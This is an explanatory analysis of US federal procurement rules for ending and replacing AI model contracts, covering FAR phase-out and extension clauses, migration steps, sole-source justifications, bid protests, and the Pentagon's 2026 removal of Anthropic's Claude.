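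Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires contracting officers to include the clause in a service contract when two conditions are met. First, the services are vital and must continue without interruption, and a successor may be able to take them over. Second, the government expects difficulties during the transition. One example in Part 37 is work that requires staff with special security clearances, so a model on a classified network should easily satisfy the second condition. Whether the model is vital depends on its function. A model that picks out urgent intelligence reports is probably vital, while one that drafts newsletters is not.

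The overhauled text, as reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Part 37* (2025), keeps the clause's 1991 wording. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would tie reimbursement to the type of contract and remove the explicit limit on profit. If the agency's deadline for using the option passes during a government shutdown caused by a lapse in funding, the proposal would also let the two sides extend it, but no later than 30 days after the lapse ends. Because both sides must agree, a supplier that wants to leave could decline.

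### Whether the clauses survive a termination

Clause 52.237-3 refers only to a contract that "expires." The FAR uses "termination" for a contract that the government ends early, so a terminated supplier can argue that it owes no phase-out period. The agency could reply that the clause has the same purpose in both cases, but in a commercial contract it would also have to overcome the termination paragraph, which requires the supplier to stop work immediately.

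The extension option probably does not survive a full termination either, because no performance is left to continue once the contract has ended, though the option's text does not mention termination. A partial termination leaves both clauses in force for the remaining services.

Officials who want a handover should therefore avoid terminating the whole contract if they can. They can switch off the dangerous function, let the contract run to its end date and then use the handover clauses. If the end date is too far away, the parties can sign a modification that makes the contract expire earlier. The modification is safer if it also states that the handover duties apply after expiration or termination.

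### Why a commercial subscription often has neither

For commercial purchases, the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation requires contracting officers to use only the clauses that Part 12 prescribes, regardless of what other parts call for. The instruction to use the continuity clause is in Part 37, so an officer who buys a model on commercial terms can leave the clause out even if the service is vital. Part 12 allows option clauses in commercial contracts but does not require them.

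Both clauses apply to services, but a supplier may be selling a license. The FAR Council acknowledges that many current instructions leave contracting officers to decide whether a clause belongs in a commercial contract. Its June proposal would extend the continuity clause expressly to commercial services, but not to commercial products or off-the-shelf items. This would settle the question for a hosted model if the agency treats the model as a service, but would not help an agency that buys a software license for its own servers.

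The continuity clause does not require suppliers to put the same terms in their subcontracts. If an integrator's product uses another company's model, the integrator owes the agency 90 days of service, but the model's maker may not have agreed to supply the model past the original end date.

### The longest and the shortest wind-down

Suppose a contract ends on September 30, 2027. The clauses give the agency these outer limits:

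| Clauses in the contract | Last day of service | Time after the planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | June 29, 2028 | About nine months |
| Only 52.217-8 | March 31, 2028 | Six months |
| Only 52.237-3 | December 29, 2027 | 90 days |
| Neither | September 30, 2027 | None |

To get the full nine months, the agency has to use the six-month extension first, because the 90 days begin when the contract expires and an expired contract can't be extended. The six-month cap applies to the total extension "hereunder," which most naturally means under the option clause alone, though a supplier might argue that it limits the two periods together.

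These periods are in addition to any time left on the contract when the agency decides to leave. If a commercial contract has neither clause and the agency terminates it for convenience, the wind-down can end almost as soon as the supplier receives the notice. Neither clause permits an agency to use a product that an exclusion order forbids.

Under the text that the Department of Energy reproduces, an agency may use one fiscal year's funds for "severable" services that continue into the next, if the period is no longer than a year. Monthly access to a model would normally qualify, because the agency benefits from each month separately. An extension that starts in August can therefore run until February on the earlier year's money.

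### The steps of moving to another model

The time an agency needs depends on six pieces of work. Public estimates from 2026 are limited, partly because the Defense Department declined to discuss the details of its move away from Claude. The durations below are therefore assumptions for a medium-sized agency. The last column gives what Scientific American reported.

| Step | Assumed time | Does the old model have to be running? | Reported in 2026 |
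|---|---|---|---|
| Find every use | 3 weeks | It helps | No figure |
| Export data and logs | 1 week | No, but the account must be open | No figure |
| Rewrite prompts and connectors | 8 weeks | No | The model swap itself takes minutes; staff undo integrations one at a time |
| Security authorization | 20 weeks | No | Months even for Microsoft Office |
| Test on the agency's own cases | 4 weeks | Only to produce answers for comparison | No figure |
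| Retrain users | 4 weeks | No | Much longer than the swap |

To find every use of the model, staff begin with contracts and purchase-card records, then check network logs and access keys to see which programs send requests to it. They also ask integrators which product features depend on it. A month of logs can miss a report that runs once a quarter. Technicians can find some of the remaining uses by blocking the model for an hour and waiting for complaints, but this is only safe while they can still turn it back on.

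The agency needs to export its uploaded documents, saved prompts, user settings and records of the model's answers. People who appeal a decision may need those records later. Staff should do this early because it depends on the supplier's goodwill more than any other step, and a closed account may be impossible to reopen.

Prompts may need rewriting when an agency changes models, because the new model may give longer, vaguer or differently formatted answers. If the old model returned a claim date as numbers and the new one writes out the month, the case software may reject the record. Engineers also have to check each connector, the software that carries data between the model and another system. The Pentagon's connections were simpler than they might have been. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly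 controlled places and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. An agency whose model can take actions in other systems would also have to transfer and test the model's permissions.

Officials have to grant the replacement security authorization before it handles real data on the agency's network. This step is likely to take the longest, and it involves the new supplier much more than the old one.

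According to Scientific American, the change of model would probably affect power users most, who had built the most customized workflows and learned the old model's weaknesses. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to delegate too much to machines), thought the risk would be slightly higher in the first weeks with a new model. Retraining should therefore include examples of the new model's mistakes, which staff can collect during testing.

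If the agency does these steps one after another, they take 40 weeks, a little longer than both clauses together allow. If it starts the security review on the first day while doing the first three steps, it needs 28 weeks. If the replacement already has its authorization, the agency needs 20 weeks, which fits within the six-month extension. The handover requires the old model for at most about a month in any of these schedules. The rest of the time, the agency needs the old model only if it has no other way to do the daily work.

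### Comparing two models without running both

Testing is the usual reason for keeping an old model online, but the model's saved answers can often be used instead. Before the benefits agency from the earlier example shuts off its old model, staff save the model's recommendations on 2,000 closed applications. Months later, they give the same applications to the new model and find that it disagrees with the old one on 120 of them.

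Examiners have to decide which model was right in each of those 120 cases. They can't rely on the outcomes recorded in the files, because examiners almost always followed the old model. At 15 applications a day, the review takes one examiner eight days. Suppose the new model was right in 75 cases and the old one in 45. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the new model is very probably better on applications like these.

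A smaller test might have shown nothing. With 200 applications and the same rate of disagreement, there would be only 12 cases to review. Chance alone would produce a split of seven to five, or a more uneven one, about three quarters of the time.

This method shows which model is better, but both may be bad, and they may make the same mistake on the same application. That matters a great deal when the agency is dropping a model because it is unsafe. Examiners should therefore also read a random sample of the cases where the models agree. Reading 300 would take 20 examiner-days. Saved answers are also less useful if benefit rules change during the handover, since the old model never processed applications under the new rules.

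### What the supplier keeps

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it responds. For most commercial models, the supplier owns the weights and does not give customers a copy. Neither 52.217-8 nor 52.237-3 changes this, so when access ends, the agency can't move the old model to another company's servers. It can do so with an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the weights under a license that lets others run it.

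An agency that pays to train a model further on thousands of its own decisions still depends on the supplier's model, even if its contract says it owns the result. This fine-tuning adjusts the supplier's weights or adds a small file of changes that works only with them. Some search tools also depend on a particular supplier's model, which they use to turn documents into lists of numbers. A different model produces different numbers, so an agency that switches models has to process its whole document collection again.

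If the agency keeps the training examples, instructions and test cases from the original fine-tuning, it can use them to fine-tune the replacement model, although it has to pay for the work again and repeat the tests. It should check the old license before adding the old model's answers to the training examples, because suppliers may forbid customers to use outputs to train a competing model. GSA's draft AI clause includes terms on portability and successor models, but an agency whose contract has no such terms may have to negotiate for its own files.

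### How a handover goes wrong

An unwilling supplier can do a lot of damage without clearly breaking the contract. It can keep the model online and hold the scheduled training sessions while answering the successor's technical questions slowly and briefly. The continuity clause requires best efforts and good-faith negotiation, but it sets no deadline for agreeing on a plan and provides no substitute plan if the talks fail. The contracting officer can refuse to pay unreasonable costs and give the supplier a poor performance rating. But the threat of termination has little effect when the contract is ending anyway, and a supplier that an agency has barred has less reason to care about its rating. Some suppliers cooperate even then, as Anthropic did when it offered the Pentagon continued support at nominal cost.

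Losing a few engineers can be just as serious. Suppose three engineers with security clearances built 36 connections between a model and a classified network, and each can take apart and rebuild two a week, so the job takes them six weeks together. If two of them leave when they hear that the contract is ending, the third needs 18 weeks, which is longer than the 90-day phase-out. The clause obliges the supplier to let people stay, but they can still leave, and a new engineer may wait months for a clearance. An agency can reduce the risk by having all three describe their connections in writing during the first week, before any of them has another job.

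Testing may also never finish. Each round reveals new differences between the models, the new supplier releases an improved version, and someone asks for another month. The old supplier is paid for every extension, so it has no reason to hurry. Meanwhile, the agency pays for two models, and staff keep using the one it decided to stop using.

Officials can prevent this by choosing the test cases and the passing score before the first extension begins. Under the overhauled Part 37, agencies must already put measurable performance standards in performance-based service contracts as far as practicable, and those standards can serve as the passing score. Officials should also set a date on which the work moves to the fallback if the new model has not passed. Using six one-month extensions instead of a single six-month extension would give them five chances to check testing progress before extending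 again.

The six-month cap on 52.217-8 is one of the few fixed limits in these rules that pushes an agency to stop using the old service. But the cap applies only to that option, so an agency that is still testing the replacement when the option runs out may look for a bridge contract with the old supplier.

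## Buying a replacement without full competition

An agency that has used up its extension option and still needs a model must sign a new contract, with the old supplier or another company. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 normally requires full and open competition, in which every responsible company may bid. This can take most of a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the Defense Department's high-value competitive contracts took an average of 322 days from solicitation to award in fiscal years 2019 through 2022. The average for all its competitive contracts was 31 days.

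The act has seven exceptions, and agencies use them heavily. In fiscal year 2025 they committed about $793 billion to contracts, including almost $278 billion (35%) awarded without full and open competition. For nearly three quarters of the money spent under the exceptions, agencies had found that only one responsible source could meet the need.

### Purchases that need no exception

A contracting officer should first check whether the competition rule applies. Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul* does not cover changes within the scope of an existing contract, or options whose prices the agency evaluated in the original competition. It also excludes purchases under simplified procedures, which have their own competition rules and can cover commercial products and services worth up to $9 million. Other transaction agreements are outside the act.

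An agency that can order from several AI companies under a multiple-award contract must normally give each of them a "fair opportunity" to compete for an order. By statute, it can skip this step if the need is too urgent to wait or if only one of the companies can supply something unique or highly specialized. It can also skip it for a logical follow-on to an earlier order for which all the companies had a fair opportunity. An agency can use the urgency exception to bring in a replacement, but the follow-on exception normally helps the company that already has the work.

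The codified FAR lists these exceptions in 16.505. The FAR Council proposed a new version of Part 16 in September 2026, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, but only Congress can change the statutory exceptions.

### The exceptions that suit a sudden stop

Section 6.103-1, formerly 6.302-1, lets an agency buy from one company if no other responsible company, and no other type of product, can meet its needs. This is hard to show for a general-purpose language model, because several companies sell them. It is easier if the agency needs a model that can run on a particular classified network and only one model is approved for that network. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard may also use this exception when a small number of companies qualify.

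Section 6.103-2, formerly 6.302-2, covers "unusual and compelling urgency." The agency must show that the government would suffer serious injury, financial or otherwise, unless it could limit the number of companies it asks for offers. It must still ask as many companies as practicable. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, usually $350,000, the contract may last only as long as it takes to meet the urgent need and hold a competition. It may not exceed one year, including options, unless the agency head finds exceptional circumstances.

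In *Ceres Environmental Services v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims upheld an urgent 100-day contract to clear debris after a tornado in Kentucky. The Army Corps of Engineers had compared four ways of buying the work and concluded that even the fastest form of competition would take at least 30 days. The court held that serious harm to the public counts as injury to the government, rejecting the losing company's argument that the tornado had injured Kentucky's residents, not the United States. A benefits agency could argue that harm to applicants who would otherwise wait months for a decision also counts as injury to the government.

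An agency may not justify any of these exceptions by its own lack of planning. An agency that has just learned its model is unsafe has a good answer to a charge of poor planning, but one whose contract is expiring on a date it has known for a year does not. An exclusion order is a harder case because the program office may have had no warning of it, but a rival vendor could still ask why the office had planned no fallback for an essential function.

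An agency can use the national security exception, 6.103-6, only if disclosing what it needs would compromise national security. The State Department used it to book hotel rooms in Kyiv during the war, since a public request could have endangered its travelers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exception does not apply merely because the purchase is classified or the supplier's staff need access to secrets. An agency head can also declare that competition is not in the public interest, but this exception is poorly suited to an emergency because the agency head must notify Congress at least 30 days before the award.

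### What the agency must write, and who approves it

For most of these awards, the contracting officer writes a justification that covers:

- what the agency needs and what it expects to cost
- which exception applies, and why the supplier's qualifications or the nature of the purchase require it
- the market research and the efforts to find other suppliers
- which companies expressed interest in writing
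- why the price will be fair and reasonable
- what the agency may do to remove barriers to competition before it buys the product again

An urgent award also needs an estimate or other explanation of the harm the government would suffer. The officer must complete the justification before making an award under the other exceptions, but may complete it after an urgent award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay.

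The level of approval required depends on the contract's value, including options. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the limits for civilian agencies. Congress then raised the Pentagon's limits much further in a defense act signed on December 18, 2025, as McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA* explains. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists the new Pentagon levels.

| Who approves | Most civilian agencies | Defense Department |
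|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Up to $900,000 | Up to $10 million |
| Competition advocate | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million |
| Head of the procuring activity | Up to $90 million | Up to $500 million |
| Senior procurement executive | Above $90 million | Above $500 million |

At a civilian agency, a $10 million award made without full competition for ten months of access to a model needs approval from the competition advocate, an official whose job is to challenge barriers to competition. A Pentagon contracting officer can approve the same award alone because the Pentagon's approval limits are higher. Those limits help the Pentagon replace a supplier quickly, but they also make it easier to keep the old one without outside scrutiny.

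The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6* also requires an officer who relies on the one-source exception to first post a public notice to find out whether other companies can do the work. A senior official can waive the notice.

Agencies must normally publish a justification within 14 days of the award, or within 30 days if the award was urgent, and leave it online for at least 30 days. They do not have to publish it if doing so would compromise national security, so the public may never see why an intelligence office kept a model or chose its successor.

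### When switching costs justify staying

The follow-on rule, part of the one-source exception, lets an agency treat the original supplier as the only source if switching suppliers would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate substantial costs that the government does not expect to recover through competition. Any agency can use the rule for major systems and highly specialized equipment, but only the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard can also use it for highly specialized services, which makes it more useful to them for hosted AI.

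Suppose a military office pays $1 million a month for a model connected to its classified systems. Another supplier would have to spend $2.2 million rebuilding and testing the connections, and the office expects competition to cut the monthly price by 10%, or $100,000. The savings would take 22 months to cover the cost of switching. The follow-on rule therefore supports a one-year contract with the incumbent but not a three-year one, because competition would save $3.6 million over three years.

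Whether switching pays depends heavily on the length of the contract. An office that keeps signing one-year follow-ons can find each year that switching would not pay, even though switching at the start would have. The Pentagon's rules partly address this. A repeat follow-on must include the previous justification, so that the approving official can check whether the office removed the barriers to competition it had listed. If it did not, the new justification needs approval one level higher, unless the senior procurement executive approved the previous one.

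The office must also show that the service is "highly specialized." A chatbot that millions of people use would not normally qualify, but the same model with custom connections to classified data might.

License terms can raise the cost of switching too. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Implement Updated Guidance for Managing Restrictive Licenses* (2024) examined six agencies' experience with software licenses that limit or impede the use of cloud computing. NASA and the departments of Justice, Transportation and Veterans Affairs reported effects such as higher costs or less choice of cloud provider, according to FedScoop's *GAO wants agencies to update cloud computing guidance to manage restrictive licensing*. An earlier GAO study found that the Defense Department's guidance and plans did not fully cover how to identify such restrictions and did not address how to reduce their effects.

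GAO studied cloud software in general, so these findings do not show how much AI licenses cost agencies that leave. But the same problem could arise if an agency's license forbids it to move saved prompts or a fine-tuned model to another provider. The agency could then cite that restriction in its own contract as a reason to stay with the supplier.

### Two justifications from one set of facts

Suppose the benefits agency's contract ends on March 31, after the agency has used all six months of the extension option. The agency still uses the old model, though only for approvals, because without it the examiners can decide just 300 of the 900 applications that arrive each day.

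A full competition would take ten months. Three other companies have models with the necessary security authorization, and the fastest could start work in eight weeks. The agency could write either of these justifications:

| | Extend the incumbent | Bring in a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Keep processing 900 applications a day without a gap | Process 900 a day, with reliable recommendations on denials too |
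| Exception | Urgency, 6.103-2 | Urgency, 6.103-2 |
| Harm without the award | 3,000 more undecided applications each week from April 1 | The same backlog, and no examiner time to reopen wrongful denials |
| Why this company | No other can work on April 1 | It can start soonest |
| Efforts to find others | Ask the three rivals how soon they could start | Ask the three rivals for short offers |
| Period | Ten months | Eight months, after eight weeks of setup |
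| Price | $10 million | $8.8 million, plus $2.2 million for setup |
| Next step | Full competition | Full competition |

How the agency describes its need largely determines which vendors qualify. Only the incumbent can provide "uninterrupted operation of the current service." If the agency instead describes the need as accurate decisions, the three rivals become candidates, and the incumbent's failures on denials count against it.

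The extension is easy to defend for the first eight weeks, because no one else could do the work. After that, it is much harder to defend, since an urgent contract may last no longer than necessary and a rival could have taken over. The replacement offers a better service later, but using it without the extension would leave a gap in which 24,000 applications pile up.

The agency would do better to extend the incumbent's contract for two months and ask the three rivals for offers during the first weeks. The extension costs $2 million, and the agency can defend each award by pointing to the period when it needs that supplier. Both awards are still open to the objection that the agency had six months of warning and should have held a competition. The agency could answer that its tests of the replacement models took longer than planned, but a rival might call that poor planning too.

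### How a rival can challenge the award

Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award can file a bid protest with the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. A supplier under an exclusion order may struggle to protest the award to its replacement, because it could not have received the contract itself.

One successful protest concerned a Job Corps center in Kentucky, which provides job training and housing for young people around the clock. The Labor Department announced plans to give the current operator a six-month contract, extendable by another six, and gave other companies eight days to show that they could do the work. It awarded the contract the next day. In *Career Services Development Corporation*, GAO agreed that the center had to stay open but sustained the protest, because the department could not have considered a rival's statement that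 arrived after the award. An agency that wants to keep its AI supplier has to give competitors a real chance to respond, even if it thinks none could start in time.

In one decision, GAO accepted a sole-source contract with the incumbent while the agency corrected a flawed competition, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO*, a post on a government-contracts law blog. In fiscal year 2025, GAO received 1,688 cases and sustained 14% of the protests it decided on the merits. That percentage excludes cases in which agencies fixed the problem before GAO decided.

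### How a protest can prolong the old service

A timely protest at GAO normally triggers an automatic stay. If the agency has not awarded the contract, it cannot award it while the protest is pending. If the agency has already awarded the contract, it must suspend work under it, provided GAO notifies the agency within 10 days of the award or five days after a required debriefing. GAO has 100 days from the filing to decide. The Court of Federal Claims has no automatic stay, so a company that protests there must persuade a judge to issue an injunction.

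The stay stops the replacement, but it does not require the agency to keep using the old model. An agency with no fallback, though, may have to ask the incumbent to continue. On a contract worth $1 million a month, a 100-day stay could bring the incumbent about $3.3 million in revenue.

The head of the procuring activity can override the stay in writing if urgent and compelling circumstances that significantly affect the country's interests will not permit waiting for GAO's decision. After an award, the official can also override it by finding that continued work is in the country's best interests. A rival can challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims. An agency replacing an unsafe model has a strong argument for an override, especially if it has recorded how many cases its staff can handle without a model. The argument is weaker if the incumbent's model works well and the agency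 is switching mainly to save money.

Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a common suspicion that incumbents protest to gain extra months of work. Congress responded with section 875 of the defense act signed in December 2025, which told the Pentagon to write rules within six months. According to Harrison's *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* (2026), contracting officers will be able to withhold up to 5% of payments owed to an incumbent during a protest-related bridge contract or extension. The government keeps the money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lack of any reasonable legal or factual basis.

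In the example above, 5% is about $165,000. An incumbent with a 10% profit margin would lose half its profit from the extra 100 days, but only if its protest was baseless. The penalty may therefore discourage baseless protests while having little effect on weak but arguable ones. It also applies only to protests filed at GAO. Stephen Bacon, a lawyer at Rogers Joseph O'Donnell, told Washington Technology that more companies could go to the Court of Federal Claims instead.

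The FAR Council is trying to move some disputes to the agencies. In its June 2026 proposal, it sets a 35-day target for agency-level protests and expresses skepticism toward incumbents that complain of disruption, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026). *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that agencies could also give protesters a redacted copy of the evaluation when they seek review above the contracting officer. An agency protest generally triggers a stay too, so a 35-day decision could shorten the incumbent's extra time by about two months. But a company that loses could still go to GAO and start a second wait.

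### What GAO found about bridge contracts

A bridge contract with the incumbent covers the gap until a competed contract begins. The FAR did not define the term, so GAO wrote its own definition for a 2015 study. GAO reviewed 73 bridge contracts at the departments of Defense, Justice, and Health and Human Services, according to Government Executive's *Temporary 'Bridge Contracts' Risk Overpayments* (2015). It examined 29 in depth and found that six had lasted longer than three years, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov.

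The study covered only some bridge contracts, so six out of 29 should not be taken as a government-wide rate. It shows that a supposedly temporary contract can outlast an ordinary one. Some agencies had awarded one bridge contract after another. The one-year limit on urgent awards does not necessarily prevent this, because it applies to a contract's period of performance, and a new award can start a new period.

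GAO found that many of the delays behind bridge contracts were foreseeable or preventable. The causes included poor planning and acquisition staff who were too few or too inexperienced. According to an article on DVIDS, the military's media service, contracting officers who are already late with a competition must also justify and award the bridge contract, which leaves them less time to finish the competition.

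GAO recommended that the White House's procurement policy office define bridge contracts and issue guidance. It later reviewed a representative sample of 171 noncompetitive information technology contracts and orders from fiscal year 2016 at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and reported that there was still no government-wide definition. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that neither statute nor the FAR defines the term, which makes it impossible to identify bridge contracts systematically in federal contract data. As a result, no one can say how often agencies use them to keep AI models running.

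The available figures on urgent awards are too broad to fill this gap. Spending under the urgency exception rose from $4.0 billion in all of fiscal year 2025 to $18.4 billion in the first half of fiscal year 2026, but Homeland Security accounted for 92% of the later figure. The total includes bridge contracts with incumbents, awards to new suppliers and purchases unrelated to a handover.

### How existing awards helped the Pentagon switch

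When the Pentagon barred Anthropic in March 2026, it already had 2025 other transaction agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. It could give those companies more work within the agreements' scope without a sole-source justification. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said soon after the ban that the Pentagon had deployed OpenAI's technology in the preceding weeks and would deploy the others', Perez reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk.

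Palantir used Claude inside its products. If an integrator, rather than the government, buys the model, it can switch suppliers without the government making a new award, though it may need the government's agreement to change its own contract. Michael told reporters at a roundtable that users of the Maven system had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

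In his remarks, Michael did not say whether each deployment used a 2025 award, an amendment or a new agreement. The 2025 awards clearly gave the department a way to switch without a new sole-source contract, but it may not have used them for every replacement. The awards also did not make the replacements ready. Although the Pentagon had signed agreements with four companies, Michael said it had been "solely reliant on one model," which he called a mistake.

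The prototype agreements could also make later purchases easier. Under Department of Defense rules, a production contract that follows a prototype agreement is exempt from Part 6 if the agreement provided for one and the legal conditions are met, which generally include a competition for the prototype agreement and successful completion of the prototype. If both OpenAI and Google qualified, for example, the department could buy from either without repeating the competition.

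Agencies that buy under the FAR can also build up a second supplier by excluding the incumbent from a competition. Section 6.102-1 allows this when the aim is to establish or maintain an alternative source, for instance to ensure a continuous supply of a service. All other responsible companies may bid, and the agency needs no sole-source justification, but the agency head or a designee must sign written findings specific to that purchase. A benefits agency could award a small contract for a second model while the first still works, then pay the new supplier to connect the model and test it on closed applications.

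## Setting a removal deadline: the Pentagon and Claude in 2026

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude and appears to have taken a little over seven. It moved the deadline twice. One of its laboratories sent contractors formal instructions after more than half of the final period had passed.

### A deadline that moved twice

President Trump's order of February 27 gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. Defense Secretary Hegseth said this time was for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Neither man published a count of the systems that used Claude. Seventeen former national security officials later complained in a court brief that the penalty came before any administrative work, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to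 reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026).

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, implemented the announcement with a March 6 memo giving military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On April 2 she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days. The press did not report the new deadline until a reporter obtained the second memo for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

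| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Instruction | Removal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth | Phase out Claude within six months | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies | Remove it within 180 days of the memo | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies | Remove it within 180 days of the new memo | September 29 |
| May 21 | Air Force | Carry out Davies's memo | No separate date reported |
| July 9 | Air Force Research Laboratory | Contractors report any use by August 1, then remove it | September 1 |

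The second memo omitted only the statement that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk." A week earlier, a California court had blocked one of the two designations but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Davies probably rewrote the memo to rely on that freedom, although the Pentagon did not answer questions about it.

Restarting the count gave everyone another 27 days. Offices that had done nothing in March benefited most, and those that had already removed Claude gained nothing from starting early.

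### How 180 days became 54

Each level of the military took time to write its own instructions. The Air Force needed seven weeks to issue an order less than a page long, and the laboratory's formal notice came seven weeks after that. The 180 days that began on April 2 therefore divided up like this:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From Davies's second memo to the Air Force order | 49 |
| From the Air Force order to the laboratory's notice | 49 |
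| For contractors to find and report their use of Anthropic products | 23 |
| For contractors to remove them | 31 |
| Held back by the laboratory for paperwork and contract changes | 28 |
| **Total** | **180** |

A contractor that first received instructions on July 9 had 54 days to comply, or 30% of the total period. Some had heard earlier, and the laboratory told companies that had answered a previous notification to disregard the July 9 one. Defense contractors could have read about the ban in February, but the news reports did not specify which products counted or how to report them. Hegseth's ban originally covered all business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon later narrowed it to work on defense contracts. A company that waited for written instructions may therefore have avoided unnecessarily removing Claude from civilian work.

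The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). If the same 30 days ran from the April memo, notices were due by May 2, and the laboratory's formal notice was 68 days late.

For many contractors, finding Anthropic's products was probably harder than removing them. The laboratory's notice covered products and services from Anthropic and any affiliated entity, anywhere in a contractor's systems. A contractor that had never bought anything from Anthropic might still use a document tool that sends text to another company's search service, which uses Claude to write summaries. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that companies could struggle even to show that their software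 contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Contractors that already used several models had less reason to worry. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language-model supplier (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

### Who could get an exemption

Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she said she would grant them only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances." A unit had to show that it needed Claude for a mission-critical activity directly supporting national security operations and that "no viable alternative exists." It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

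The exemption test is stricter than the civilian waiver test for high-impact AI, but both favor units that have not prepared. Neither CBS News nor Alper reports a time limit on exemptions, so a unit that received one might have had little reason to look for an alternative.

Davies also told officials to remove Claude first from systems that support the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Those systems were among the most likely to qualify for an exemption. The removal order and the exemption are compatible if commanders start early on the hardest systems and ask for more time only when they cannot finish, but a commander who expects an exemption may not start at all.

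Having one person decide should make decisions more consistent, but it can also slow them down. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests." If 200 units had each submitted a plan during the last month, Davies would have had to rule on about ten every working day.

By early December, there was no public report that she had granted any exemptions. She may have granted some that are classified. Few units may have needed one, because moving the deadline from August 27 to September 29 had already given every user an extra month without a risk plan.

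### The National Security Agency's separate route

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts communications, kept using Anthropic's technology during the phase-out. Two sources told Axios in April (*Scoop*, 2026) that the agency had access to Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model. One said use was also spreading elsewhere in the department.

In May, officials said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, attributes this to a shortage of computer chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT required an Nvidia chip that the agencies' classified networks lacked, while Mythos could also run on older chips. In addition, OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA.

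These facts might have satisfied the "no viable alternative" part of Davies's test. But the permission reportedly came from the White House, so a well-connected agency had another way to keep the product. Anthropic and the government were also finalizing a classified contract for the NSA that omitted the "any lawful use" language that had caused the dispute and barred use of the model on Americans' data. That restriction resembles one of the two that Anthropic had refused to drop in February.

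Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, tried to separate the company's status as a vendor from the importance of Mythos. He said that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor but called Mythos a "national security moment," MeriTalk reported. Meanwhile, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 29 that White House staff were drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models. A program manager who read that article could reasonably have guessed that the ban would end soon and delayed the expensive work of replacing Claude.

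### Using Claude in a war while removing it

The war with Iran began the day after the president's order. Claude was then the only commercial AI model in use on the Pentagon's classified systems, so removing it immediately would have left those systems without a comparable model.

A person familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarized large numbers of intelligence reports, picking out relevant information faster than analysts could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a person still involved in the decisions. His figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't show how much of it depended on Claude. The Pentagon has not explained how it used AI to find targets in Iran.

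On March 5, the day the Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation, Amodei offered to provide Anthropic's models "at nominal cost and with continuing support from our engineers" for as long as the transition took, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Anthropic said in the same statement that it would sue, but it did not use the war as leverage.

The offer protected the military from a sudden loss of service. It also meant that only the Pentagon's own orders gave the August 27 deadline force. An office loses very little by missing a deadline if its supplier will continue service for as long as necessary and charge almost nothing, whereas a planned server shutdown would force it to be ready in time.

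### When the replacements became available

OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the order against Anthropic, according to Scientific American, but signing a deal does not immediately give analysts a working model. In early May, more than two months into the original six-month removal period, DW reported that the Pentagon would integrate more companies' systems into networks approved for information up to the secret level. Later that month, the chip shortage was still keeping the newest ChatGPT models off the spy agencies' classified networks.

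The Pentagon did not need to replace Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, because talks with Anthropic about adding it had failed. The platform still shows how long approvals can take. The companies behind ChatGPT and Grok had held Pentagon agreements for more than a year when the two products joined Google's Gemini there on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

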